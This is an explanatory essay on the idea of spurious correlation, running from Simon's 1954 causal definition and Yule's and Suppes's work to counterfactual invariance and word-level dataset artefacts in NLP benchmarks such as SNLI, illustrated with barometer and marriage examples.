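# Simon's 1954 definition of spurious correlation, and features that predict a label without affecting it

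## Predicting a label and affecting it

In 1954, the American social scientist Herbert Simon defined two variables as spuriously correlated if they vary together but have no causal relation in a wider system of equations. Machine learning researchers later adopted the phrase, often without formally defining it, as Eisenstein notes in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022). They mostly apply it to a part of an input that a trained model uses to predict an answer but that someone thinks it should ignore. They may have any of three objections, and one can hold without the others: that this part of the input predicts the answer at all, that it has no effect on the answer, or that a model relying on it fails on new data.

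A *feature* is a measurable part of an input, such as a word in a review, that a model may use to predict. A *label* is the quantity to be predicted, such as whether the review is positive. In another example, the feature is whether the needle of a household barometer has fallen, and the label is whether a storm follows. Low air pressure produces both, so a fallen needle is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits a version of this example that uses a column of mercury to Richard Jeffrey, who published it in 1969.

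### Reading the needle

Suppose that someone keeps a weather diary for 200 days in a stormy place. The figures are invented and conveniently round.

| Pressure | Needle | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fallen | 90 | 72 |
| Low | Not fallen | 10 | 8 |
| Normal | Fallen | 10 | 2 |
| Normal | Not fallen | 90 | 18 |

Let X = 1 mean that the needle fell, Y = 1 that a storm followed and L = 1 that the pressure was low, with 0 meaning the opposite. The *conditional probability* of a storm given a fallen needle, P(Y = 1 | X = 1), is the probability of both divided by the probability of a fallen needle. The needle fell on 100 days and a storm followed on 74 of them, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.74. A storm followed on 26 of the 100 days when the needle stayed up, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) is 0.26. Over the whole diary, the probability of a storm is 0.5. A feature is *informative* if its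 value, taken alone, changes the probability of the label. The needle is informative because the probability of a storm is higher than 0.5 when it falls and lower when it stays up.

*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities vary together along a straight line, though writers on machine learning often use the word for any statistical dependence. The usual coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. It is 0.48 between needle and storm, 0.8 between needle and pressure, and 0.6 between storm and pressure.

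The pressure is a *common cause*, or confounder: a third variable that affects both of two correlated variables. The diary shows what becomes of the needle's predictive value once the pressure is known. On low-pressure days a storm came 80% of the time whether the needle had fallen (72 days of 90) or not (8 of 10). On the other days it came 20% of the time, again in both rows. *Partial correlation* condenses this comparison into one number. It is the correlation left between two variables after the linear effect of a third is removed from both:

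r(X, Y | L) = [r(X, Y) − r(X, L) · r(Y, L)] / √([1 − r(X, L)²] · [1 − r(Y, L)²])

In the diary, the numerator is 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the pressure accounts for the whole correlation between the needle and the storm.

A partial correlation can vanish because of a common cause, but it can also vanish because of a *mediator*, a variable through which one variable affects another. Papineau (1978) compares the barometer with the condensation of water vapour, which a drop in pressure also causes and which does lead to rain. If pressure affected rain only through condensation, then pressure would not improve a forecast among days with equal condensation, and its correlation with rain would vanish just as the needle's did. Yet pressure does affect the rain. Papineau distinguishes the two cases by what would have happened otherwise, which the diary does not record. The rain would have come even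 if the barometer had not fallen, but it would not have come without the condensation.

### Moving the needle

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. For the barometer there are three:

- L := N_L
- X := f_X(L, N_X)
- Y := f_Y(L, N_Y)

The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left, so the equation can't be rearranged as in ordinary algebra. Each noise term N, which statisticians and economists call the *error term*, stands for all the causes left out of the model, such as a sticking needle in N_X or the humidity in N_Y. The model matches the diary if N_L makes the pressure low on half of all days, X copies L except on the one day in ten when N_X reverses it, and Y copies L except on one day in five.

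*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) points out that assuming independent noise terms rules out hidden common causes, because an unmeasured variable that affected two of the measured ones would make their noise terms dependent. If the diarist could not measure pressure and dropped L from the model, pressure would enter the noise terms of both X and Y, and the two terms would rise and fall together.

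An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the other equations of the model as they are. The notation is do(X := x). In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), it "overrides the normal equation" for the variable. Somebody who tapes the needle down replaces the second equation with X := 1. The first and third stay put, and since X occurs in neither of them, storms arrive as before, on half of all days:

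- P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.74, but P(Y = 1 | do(X := 1)) = 0.5
- P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.26, but P(Y = 1 | do(X := 0)) = 0.5

The figures on the left differ from each other because a needle that moved normally gives information about what moved it, while a taped one gives information only about the tape. A randomised trial relies on the same fact. The experimenter assigns the drug by coin toss, which breaks the link between taking the drug and whatever else usually goes with taking it.

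Interventions concern what happens across many days, but Papineau's remark about the rain concerned a single occasion. That requires a *counterfactual*, which is the value a variable would have taken in this very case if another had been different. The diary has 74 days on which the needle fell and a storm came, 72 with low pressure and 2 with normal pressure and an unusual storm. To find out whether the storm would have come on one of those days if the needle had not fallen, we work out what the evidence implies about that day's noise, replace the equation for X with X := 0, and run the model again with the same noise. The third equation has the same L and N_Y as before, so the storm comes on all 74 days. Computing the effect of an intervention requires only changing the equations, whereas, as *From Statistical to Causal Learning* explains, a counterfactual also requires updating the noise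 in light of what happened.

Y(x) is the value the label would have had if X had been set to x and the noise left unchanged. In the barometer model, Y(0) = Y(1) on every day. No diary could confirm this directly, because on any given day the needle is either down or up. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case, which Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, call the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name they take from the statistician Paul Holland. The claim that Y(0) = Y(1) therefore relies on a model.

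### The same on average, different in every case

Even many experiments would not get around the problem. If storms occur half the time whether the needle is taped up or down, the needle's position doesn't affect how often storms occur overall, but it could still make a difference in individual cases.

In a second imagined world, a fair coin U lands every morning where nobody can see it. If it shows 0, a storm comes exactly when the needle is down; if it shows 1, exactly when the needle is up. The storm Y is then the *exclusive-or* of the needle X and the coin, written Y := X ⊕ U, which equals 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they agree.

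| Needle X | Coin U | Storm Y | Storm if the needle had been set the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If an experimenter tapes the needle down, a storm comes when the coin shows 0, and if they tape it up, a storm comes when the coin shows 1. Each happens half the time, so P(Y = 1 | do(X := x)) is one half for both values of x, as with the real barometer. The experimenter could not tell the two worlds apart by counting storms, however many times they repeated the experiment. But the last column is the reverse of the one before it in every row, which means that changing X flips Y in every case.

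In this second world, if the coin is hidden, a storm is as likely after a fallen needle as after a raised one. X alone therefore gives no information about Y, even though Y depends on it completely. The partial correlation between X and Y, controlling for the coin U, is also zero, because X is uncorrelated with both Y and U, which makes the numerator of the formula zero. Partial correlation measures only linear dependence, and Y's dependence on X has no linear component.

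Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use this model to separate two definitions. The weaker one requires the outcome to have the same distribution whichever value the variable is set to by intervention. The stronger one requires the outcome itself to be the same in each case, with probability one. The exclusive-or satisfies the weaker definition but not the stronger, since the probability that Y(0) = Y(1) is zero. Fawkes and Evans also prove that equal distributions guarantee equal outcomes in each case only if the distributions are conditional on the outcome that actually occurred. The table shows why. Anyone who knows that the needle was down and a storm came can infer that the coin showed 0, so raising the needle would have prevented the storm.

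A bet on a coin toss is a more realistic example with the same structure as the hidden coin that governs the weather. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) borrows it from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In one version, the player wins by guessing the toss correctly. In the other, the player wins if the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. The average effect of guessing heads rather than tails is zero in both versions, because neither guess wins more often. But a losing player would have won with the other guess only in the first version.

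The ambiguity grows with the number of variables. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) considers m separate pairs of variables, each joined either by an exclusive-or of this kind or by noise alone. The resulting 2^m models predict the same result for every possible experiment that fixes variables from outside, but they differ in what they imply would have happened in individual cases.

### A property of the label and a property of the predictor

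Later writers on spurious correlation adopted the stronger, case-by-case condition under the name *counterfactual invariance*, though they use that name for two things.

A label is *counterfactually invariant* to a feature if changing the feature by intervention would leave the label of each example the same: Y(x) = Y(x′) for all values x and x′. This is a fact about the world, or about a causal model of it. Eisenstein uses the term in this sense when he calls the label and a feature counterfactually invariant if interventions on the feature do not affect the label "for any given example". Storms are counterfactually invariant to the needle in the first world but not in the second.

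*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2021) calls a trained model *counterfactually invariant* to a feature if its output would stay the same when the feature was changed by intervention. In the paper's notation, Z is whatever should not influence the prediction, X is the entire input, and a predictor f must satisfy f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. The input is written as X(z) because changing Z may alter several parts of it at once. For example, if the diarist also pencils a note each time the needle falls, then keeping the needle up on one of those days would also remove the note from the record. The paper's examples are texts, such as a restaurant review in which "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food" and the predicted sentiment should not change.

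Either a label or its predictor can be invariant to a feature when the other is not. A forecaster that announces a storm whenever the needle has fallen is right on 74% of the days in the diary. The storms are invariant to the needle, but the forecasts are not, since anyone can change them by moving the needle with a finger. A forecaster that uses the air pressure from a weather station instead is right on 80% of days, and its forecasts are as invariant to the needle as the storms are. In the world of the hidden coin, a forecaster that announces a storm every morning is invariant to the needle, but the storms depend on the needle every time.

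Veitch and colleagues note that their condition applies to the predicted label, while the intuition that a model should satisfy it rests on how the true label behaves. The predicted label's behaviour is also easier to check. An engineer can run a predictor twice on the same day's record, once as it stands and once with the needle reading edited, although the result is only as good as the edit, because nobody has observed the record that the other reading would really have produced. Nobody can rerun the day's weather with a different needle reading. The justification for requiring a forecaster to ignore the needle is therefore a belief about storms, which testing the forecaster cannot establish.

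That belief is secure for the barometer, because the physics is familiar and the common cause is known. Few people would hesitate to call the correlation spurious, and it is spurious under Simon's definition. The word "amazing" in a film review predicts a positive label, but it is harder to decide whether that correlation is spurious. Replacing the word with "dreadful" may well change the label, yet under a proposal by Gardner and colleagues, which Eisenstein examines, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious.

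## Simon's definition: no causal relation in a wider model

When Simon published "Spurious Correlation: A Causal Interpretation" in 1954, statisticians had been using the phrase "spurious correlation" for more than half a century. Karl Pearson had applied it to an artefact of arithmetic. George Udny Yule had described a problem closer to the barometer example, which he called an illusory association. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits the two men with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used over the following century. Simon applied Pearson's phrase to Yule's problem and defined it by the causal relations in a model.

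### Ratios, elections and grandparents

Pearson's problem, published in 1896, concerned ratios. Suppose that three quantities are unrelated and that someone divides the first two by the third. Both ratios tend to be small when the third quantity is large, so the ratios are correlated although the quantities are not. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* gives the example of three bones of the human skeleton. If someone measures these bones in many people, regroups the measurements in random threes and divides two of each three by the third, the correlation between the ratios will probably be close to 0.5.

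Its size depends on how much each quantity varies relative to its own mean. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the standard deviations of the three quantities, each divided by its mean. The correlation between the two ratios is then approximately

v₃² / √([v₁² + v₃²] · [v₂² + v₃²])

which is exactly one half when all three are equal. An exercise in Yule's textbook takes its figures from Pearson's data on skulls, whose breadth varied by 3.89%, height by 3.50% and length by 3.24%. Put into the formula, they give a correlation of 0.43 between breadth divided by length and height divided by length, even if each breadth, height and length comes from a different skull. An anatomist who found 0.43 in real skulls would have found no more than the division produces by itself.

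Yule himself was concerned with *attributes*, which an individual either has or lacks. *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* gives the example of sorting the plants of a species into hairy and smooth. In the textbook, he warns that if two attributes occur together more often than chance would allow, this alone does not show whether the relation is direct. It may be an "illusory or misleading association", which can arise whenever a third attribute is associated with both. One of his examples is a general election in which the candidates who outspent their opponents won more often. Someone might object that the spending had no effect, because Conservatives generally spent more and also did well that year.

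In another example, half the men in a population have some attribute and a tenth of the women do, but nobody inherits it. Both members have it in 25% of father-and-son pairs and 1% of mother-and-daughter pairs. If an investigator combines equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, both members have it in 13% of all pairs, and 30% of parents have it. So 43% of the children of parents with the attribute have it (13 of 30), against 24% of the other children (17 of 70). The attribute looks hereditary, but the whole association comes from the difference between men and women. Yule's remedy is to count men and women separately. If a critic then blames another attribute, the investigator holds that one fixed too, "and so on as far as practicable".

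The procedure treats two different situations alike, as another of Yule's examples shows. An attribute in grandparents is associated with the same attribute in their grandchildren, and Yule asks whether this is due solely to the associations between grandparent and parent and between parent and child. If so, the association will disappear among families whose parents are alike, just as the advantage of the big spenders disappears among Conservatives. Yule lists both associations as illusory. But a grandmother who passes something on to her son, who passes it on to his daughter, has affected her granddaughter, whereas on the objector's account the candidates' spending had no effect on anything. The arithmetic is the same in both examples even though the causes differ, so a definition that relies on the arithmetic alone cannot distinguish them.

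### Solving the equations in order

Simon could separate them because he already had a definition of causation. He had published one version in 1952, for systems of logical statements, and another in 1953, for systems of linear equations. The second appeared in a volume by the Cowles Commission, a research group that did much to found econometrics. The economist Stephen LeRoy writes that the Cowles economists thought it a serious problem that discussions of causation were unclear, and that they proposed formal definitions of causation. He singles out Simon's.

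The 1953 chapter gives an example about wheat. Bad weather reduces the crop, and a small crop raises the price. This gives three equations, the first containing only the weather, the second the weather and the crop, and the third the crop and the price. We have to solve the first equation first, because it is the only one with a single unknown. Substituting the weather into the second equation gives the crop, and substituting the crop into the third gives the price. Simon took this order of solution as the causal order. One variable directly precedes another if it appears in the equation that determines the other and its value must be found first. Weather therefore directly precedes the crop, but it precedes the price only through the crop.

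Some systems have no such starting point. If a supply equation and a demand equation both contain price and quantity, the solver must find the two together, and neither precedes the other in the causal order. That order comes from which variables are missing from which equations, not from time.

Rewriting the equations algebraically can change the order in which they are solved. Adding the first wheat equation to the second gives a system with the same solution, and enough mixing of this kind can change the order. Fennell (2005), in *A Philosophical Analysis of Causality in Econometrics*, discusses how Simon chose between equivalent systems by asking what happens when a single coefficient changes. Each equation stands for one mechanism, such as the way rain makes wheat grow, and altering one mechanism doesn't change the others. This is close to the later idea of an intervention. Weinberger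 (2019) traces the asymmetry of today's structural equations back to Simon's ordering. Modern notation marks that asymmetry with the sign :=, while Simon wrote an ordinary equals sign and relied on the order of solution to express it.

Causal order is therefore a property of a model. Simon writes in *Models of Man* (1957), which reprints the 1953 and 1954 papers, that his concepts apply to a set of equations, "not to the 'real' world" that the equations are meant to represent (quoted on AZ Quotes). A correlation can be spurious in one model and causal in another, so researchers still have to argue for their choice of model.

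Simon needed only part of this apparatus for the 1954 paper. As Fennell points out, the paper's systems have a strict time order, so each variable depends only on earlier ones and no two have to be solved for simultaneously. The paper also adds an error term to each equation for the causes it leaves out. Within such a system, two correlated variables are spuriously correlated if neither affects the other, directly or through other variables.

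### Three coefficients from three covariances

Let x be the feature, y the label and z a third variable that might account for their correlation. Suppose that z comes first, then x, then y. With every variable measured from its mean, the general linear system is

- z = u_z
- x = a z + u_x
- y = b z + c x + u_y

The coefficient a is the direct effect of z on x, b is the direct effect of z on y, and c is the direct effect of x on y. The three u's are the error terms. An observer can record z, x and y but not the coefficients or the errors.

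What the observer can compute are averages of products. Writing E for an average over all cases, E(z²) is the variance of z and E(xz) is the *covariance* of x and z, which is their correlation before division by the two standard deviations. To find a, multiply the second equation by z and take averages:

E(xz) = a E(z²) + E(z u_x)

Since z is just u_z, the last term is the covariance of two error terms. If the errors are uncorrelated, it is zero, and

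a = E(xz) / E(z²)

The third equation needs two multiplications, because it has two unknown coefficients. Multiplying it by z and then by x gives

- E(yz) = b E(z²) + c E(xz)
- E(xy) = b E(xz) + c E(x²)

The terms containing u_y have dropped out for the same reason, since z and x consist entirely of u_z and u_x. These are two equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

- b = [E(yz) E(x²) − E(xz) E(xy)] / [E(x²) E(z²) − E(xz)²]
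- c = [E(xy) E(z²) − E(xz) E(yz)] / [E(x²) E(z²) − E(xz)²]

The formulas are easier to read if every variable has a variance of 1, because covariances are then correlations:

- a = r_xz
- b = (r_yz − r_xz r_xy) / (1 − r_xz²)
- c = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / (1 − r_xz²)

c has the same numerator as the partial correlation between x and y given z. So if z comes first and the errors are uncorrelated, the partial correlation is zero exactly when x has no effect on y. In the weather diary, where x is the needle, y is the storm and z is the pressure, the formulas give a = 0.8, b = 0.6 and c = 0.

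With standardised variables, the correlation between x and y is c + ab, where c is the direct effect and ab is the part that arises because z affects both. Fennell describes how Simon considered which coefficients could be zero and matched each pattern of zeros to a causal order.

| Coefficients | Correlation of x and y | Relation of x and y |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0, a and b not | ab | Spurious: z affects both |
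| a = 0, b and c not | c | Causal: z is a separate cause of y |
| b = 0, a and c not | c | Causal: z affects y only through x |
| None is zero | c + ab | Causal, with a contribution from z |
| c = 0, and a or b = 0 | 0 | No correlation to explain |

The correlation in the fourth row is hard to classify as either spurious or genuine. With a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the correlation between x and y is 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from the common cause. Simon's definition doesn't count this correlation as spurious, because x has some effect on y, although most of the correlation would remain without that effect. The definition depends only on whether there is a causal relation, so we have to look at the size of c to judge how much that relation matters.

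In the same row, the correlation can be zero even though x affects y. If a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and c = −0.3, then c + ab = 0. Here x lowers y directly while z raises both, and the two influences cancel. An investigator who looked for causes only among correlated variables would miss x. The hidden coin that decided the weather also made a label depend on a feature uncorrelated with it, but this example uses only linear equations.

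### Marriage, candy and housework

All of this assumed that z came first. Simon showed what depends on that assumption with two examples adapted from the sociologist Hans Zeisel. Both examples are about marriage and use averages for groups of people.

In the first example, the groups with more married members ate less candy. They were also older, and older groups ate less candy. With age held constant, the correlation between marriage and candy almost vanished. In the second example, groups of women employees with a higher proportion of married members were absent from work more often. This correlation also almost vanished once Simon held the hours of housework constant.

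Most people would draw different conclusions from the two correlations. The first is spurious, because people marry and eat less candy as they get older, and marriage itself doesn't make them eat less. But marriage did lead to absence from work, because it brought these women more housework, which kept them at home. The second correlation is therefore causal, with housework as the mediator. It bothered Simon that the statistical evidence was the same in both cases and so could not have justified the different conclusions.

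Invented numbers make the point exact. Let r_xz = 0.6, r_yz = 0.5 and r_xy = 0.3. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. If z comes first, the formulas above give a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and c = 0, so z is a common cause:

- z = u_z
- x = 0.6 z + u_x
- y = 0.5 z + u_y

If x comes first, then z, then y, the same method gives a chain:

- x = u_x
- z = 0.6 x + u_z
- y = 0.5 z + u_y

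Both systems have uncorrelated errors, and both reproduce all three correlations. In the second, the correlation of x and y is the product of the two links, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. No quantity of further data on these three variables could improve the fit of one over the other. They differ in what would follow from an intervention. Raising x by one unit does nothing to y in the first system and raises y by 0.3 on average in the second. (For candy, the signs of r_yz and r_xy would be negative, with the same result.)

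In both systems, x has no direct effect on y. In the first it has no effect at all, while in the second it still affects y through z. A zero partial correlation therefore shows, at most, that x has no direct effect on y. We can tell whether x has an indirect effect only from z's position in the causal order. If y affected z and z affected x, the correlations would be the same and the relation would also be causal, but it would run from the label, y, to the feature, x.

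In *Administrative Behavior*, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Ship of State* (2010) reprints, Simon tells of a statistician who found a high correlation between the number of old maids in English counties and the size of the clover crop. The old maids kept cats, the cats ate field mice, and the mice were enemies of the bumblebees that fertilised the clover. Simon jokingly concludes that Parliament should never pass a marriage bonus without first considering the clover. If this chain is real, the correlation is causal, and fewer old maids would mean less clover. It would therefore be wrong to call the correlation spurious because it vanished when the number of cats was held constant.

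The causal order in each of the marriage examples comes from outside the data. Marrying or giving up candy doesn't change a person's age, so age comes before both. Simon assumed that an employee's marital status did not depend on how much housework she did or how often she missed work. He called even the point about age a genuine empirical assumption, because age in these equations stands in for the bodily and social changes that accompany it. The assumption about marital status is easier to doubt, because a woman whose work already kept her from home might have put off marrying. Part of the correlation would then come from an effect in the opposite direction.

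### When correlation proves causation

Data on three variables supply three variances and three covariances, or six numbers. A linear system in which each variable may affect the other two has six coefficients, three error variances and three error covariances, or twelve unknowns. Six constraints must therefore come from outside the data. The time order sets three coefficients to zero, since later variables cannot affect earlier ones, and assuming uncorrelated errors sets the three error covariances to zero. This leaves six unknowns for six numbers. Simon made a similar count and was also six equations short before he added the assumptions.

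With two variables the assumptions go further still. Suppose that x precedes y and that

- x = v_x
- y = d x + v_y

If v_x and v_y are uncorrelated, then d = E(xy)/E(x²), which is zero exactly when the correlation is zero. Under these two conditions, Simon wrote, as quoted by Fennell, "correlation is proof of causation in the two-variable case". He had opened his paper with the slogan students learn in their first statistics course, that correlation is no proof of causation. He replied that the slogan holds only for people unwilling to grant the two conditions.

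They usually have good reason to be unwilling. In the common-cause system with the numbers above, someone who ignored z would calculate d = 0.3 and wrongly conclude that x affects y. The two-variable model leaves z in the errors, so v_x is 0.6 z + u_x and v_y is 0.5 z + u_y. The covariance of these errors is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which accounts for the entire correlation. On this account, suspecting that a correlation is spurious means suspecting that the errors of the two-variable model are correlated because they share a cause. Adding z to the model as a variable takes that cause out of the errors.

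This test relies on another assumption of the same kind, because the three-variable calculation is correct only if u_z, u_x and u_y are uncorrelated. Simon advised anyone who suspected that they were correlated to add a fourth variable, and to keep adding variables until the system seemed complete. Yule's investigator also kept holding further attributes constant, but Simon could specify the stopping point, which is a model whose omitted causes are unrelated. Fennell and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright have raised objections about whether anyone can know that they have reached it.

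Simon called the assumptions "a priori" only because they do not come from the data used to calculate the correlations. "The assumptions are clearly empirical", he wrote, as quoted in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (Denis and Legerski, 2006). They could be wrong, and other evidence could show it. For example, it is a fact about the world that people age whether or not they marry, but a table of marriages and candy consumption does not contain that fact.

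The two assumptions are rarely equally plausible. Denis and Legerski describe a 1963 study in which the sociologists Otis Duncan and Robert Hodge related men's occupational status in 1950 to their occupational status in 1940, their schooling and their fathers' occupations. The time order is hard to dispute, since nobody's job in 1950 can have affected his father's earlier career. But Duncan and Hodge could not show that the errors were uncorrelated. A family's wealth, for example, might have influenced how long a son stayed at school and which jobs he could afford to wait for.

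Denis and Legerski think this second assumption is almost never true in practice, so most applications of such models shouldn't be called causal modelling. They also cite the sociologist Hubert Blalock, who developed Simon's method in a 1964 book but wrote that nobody can test empirically whether all the relevant variables are under control. This objection is serious for surveys but applies less to randomised trials, where random assignment makes both of Simon's assumptions true by design. Unless it arose by chance, a correlation in such a trial is good evidence of an effect.

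### Suppes's version in probabilities

Simon's definition requires linear equations, but the philosopher Patrick Suppes gave one that requires only probabilities and a time order, in a 1970 book that he summarises in *Problems of Causal Analysis in the Social Sciences* (1982). In its simplest form, an earlier event is a *prima facie cause* of a later one if the later event is at least as probable given the earlier one as it is overall. The falling barometer is a prima facie cause of a storm, since a storm has probability 0.74 given the fall and 0.5 overall. A prima facie cause is *spurious* if, once we know of some still earlier event, learning of the supposed cause no longer changes the probability of the effect. Otherwise it is *genuine*. In the diary, the fallen needle is spurious because it no longer changes the probability of a storm once we know the pressure.

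Suppes cites Simon's paper as a good detailed discussion of spurious correlation, which he roughly describes as a correlation that vanishes when a third variable is held constant. Taken literally, that description would make marriage a spurious cause of absence from work, because the correlation vanishes when housework is held constant. Suppes's formal definition avoids this mistake by requiring the third event to come before the supposed cause. This rules out housework, which comes after marriage, but still allows age, which comes before it, to show that marriage is a spurious cause of eating less candy.

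Suppes applied the distinction to psychological experiments in which two people respond over many trials and each receives rewards that may depend on what both of them did. One person's response can be a prima facie cause of the other's next response. Suppes uses the axioms of his learning model, which include the assumption that the two respond independently given their histories, to prove that these causes are spurious. Only the sequence of earlier rewards is genuinely causal. As with Simon, the proof depends on a model, and Suppes likewise defines a genuine cause relative to a set of concepts. In *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, he argues that probabilities can separate genuine causes from spurious ones under his definition, provided that the set of earlier events is given, and rejects the common complaint that they cannot.

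The two definitions can still disagree. In a perfectly reliable row of three dominoes, the first always knocks over the second when it falls, the second always knocks over the third, and the second and third never fall in any other way. Once the first has fallen, the third is certain to fall, so learning that the second fell doesn't change the probability. By Suppes's definition, the second domino is therefore a spurious cause of the third, even though it knocks the third over. In Simon's system, with the dominoes as z, x and y in turn, the coefficient c is not zero, so the relation between the second and the third is causal. But an observer could not calculate c from the covariances, because the first two dominoes always fall together, which makes r_xz = 1, and the formula for c then divides by zero. Simon's definition gives the right answer here because it refers to the equations, which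 is also why an observer who has only the data cannot apply it.

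## The view that any word that predicts the label alone is spurious

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) hold that when a task requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. An observer who has only the data can apply this definition to a word by counting the labels of the texts in which it occurs. This requires no third variable, causal order or assumption about error terms.

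### What "amazing" should tell a reader

Film reviews that contain the word "amazing" are mostly positive. Gardner and colleagues accept this, and that the word is useful to anyone who only wants to sort reviews. But a reviewer can also write that a film was far from amazing, or that it is amazing anyone paid for it, or can use the word sarcastically. A competent reader handles these cases by considering the rest of the sentence. A model that has only learned that "amazing" accompanies praise has learned how often reviewers use the word that way. If it can pass a reading test with such facts about reviewers, its score is poor evidence that it can read.

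Gardner and colleagues therefore define a *competency problem* as one in which every label is equally probable given any single feature. With k labels, this means that

P(Y = y | X_i) = 1/k

for every feature X_i and every label y. Eisenstein, who calls the condition *uninformative input features* (UIF), points out that their argument needs only independence, P(Y = y | X_i) = P(Y = y). The two versions agree when the labels are equally common. When they are not, independence is the better choice. If 70% of all reviews were positive but only half of those containing "amazing", the word would meet the first version and would still be evidence of a bad review.

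A dataset can meet the condition and still have labels that are easy to predict from combinations of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four texts.

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no word alone predicts the label. But "not" and "bad" together determine it, because the label is negative when exactly one of them occurs. This is an exclusive-or, as in the example with the needle and the coin.

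Context can reverse "amazing", but that shows only that the word doesn't guarantee a positive label, not that it is uninformative. The condition requires reversals to be as common as plain uses, and in real reviews they aren't. Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that such an exact balance would be extremely rare. The condition makes more sense as a rule for building tests than as a description of how people write. Under that rule, a word is spurious if it would let a model do well without combining words. This differs from Simon's definition. In the weather diary, air pressure predicts storms even better than the needle does, so a similar rule for weather would count both as spurious, although the pressure causes the storms.

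### How annotators' habits create the correlations

Gardner and colleagues trace the correlations to the people who assemble datasets. In their model, an annotator draws texts from an unbiased source, in which half the texts containing a given word are positive. Whenever the word turns up in a negative text, the annotator discards that text with probability r and draws again. Out of 100 texts with "amazing", an annotator with r = 0.2 keeps all 50 positive ones and about 40 of the 50 negative ones, so 50 of the remaining 90, or 56%, are positive. In general,

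P(Y = 1 | X_i = 1) = 1 / (2 − r)

which rises from one half, when the annotator has no bias, to 1, when the annotator discards every negative text. Gardner and colleagues don't offer this as psychology, only as an approximation to what biased collecting produces. Collecting more texts in the same way would not help, because the size of the dataset does not appear in the formula. More annotators would help if their biases differed and cancelled out, but people who share a culture or a set of instructions will share some biases too.

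The best-known case is SNLI, a dataset for *natural language inference*. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis and is labelled by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the neutral label). The premises were photo captions. For each caption, crowd workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes some of the workers' shortcuts. They could write a true sentence by making the caption more general, such as by changing a dog running in a field to an animal outside, and a false one by denying the caption, such as by changing a boy in a pool to nobody in a pool. Among the training examples that contain "nobody", Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias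 in Data and Models*, count 2,368 labelled "contradiction" and 13 with another label.

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that the SNLI workers had followed. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict the caption. Classifiers trained on the hypotheses without the captions labelled 86% to 96% of the machine-written examples correctly, compared with 72% for SNLI. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a model that reads only one of them should do little better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. For this task, there is a strong case for treating single words as spurious.

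### Testing every word

A word's labels will rarely balance exactly, even in an unbiased dataset. Gardner and colleagues therefore test whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce. If a word occurs n times, a fraction p̂ of them with a certain label, and the condition requires the fraction p₀, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ (1 − p₀) / n)

is the number of standard errors by which the word exceeds its proper share. With Serrano and colleagues' counts, "nobody" scores about 68. For the 28,000 words of SNLI, Gardner and colleagues set a threshold that would give at most a 1% chance of even one false alarm, which works out at a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times must then have the same label in about 57% of cases to count as an *artefact*. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough.

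Earlier researchers had ranked words by the strength of the association alone, which picks out words such as "nobody" and "sleeping". The new test adds many common words that are only slightly associated with one label. "For" and "to" score highest for the neutral label, and "there" scores highest for entailment. Gardner and colleagues stress that larger datasets will also contain more artefacts by this test. This is because correlations are easier to detect in larger datasets, though they need not be any stronger.

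To test whether such slight correlations affect a model, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same word in a sentence.

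They also tested the English Web Treebank, a dataset of parsed English sentences. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" attaches to the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" attaches to the noun. The features were pairs of a verb and a preposition, and many of them lay above or close to the threshold. In a footnote, Gardner and colleagues exempt some of these pairs, such as "have" with "of", because the language itself nearly always determines the attachment. The exemption is sensible, but their definition doesn't allow it, since the pair does predict the label alone. To make the exemption, they had to judge why the feature predicts the label, which their definition had seemed to make unnecessary.

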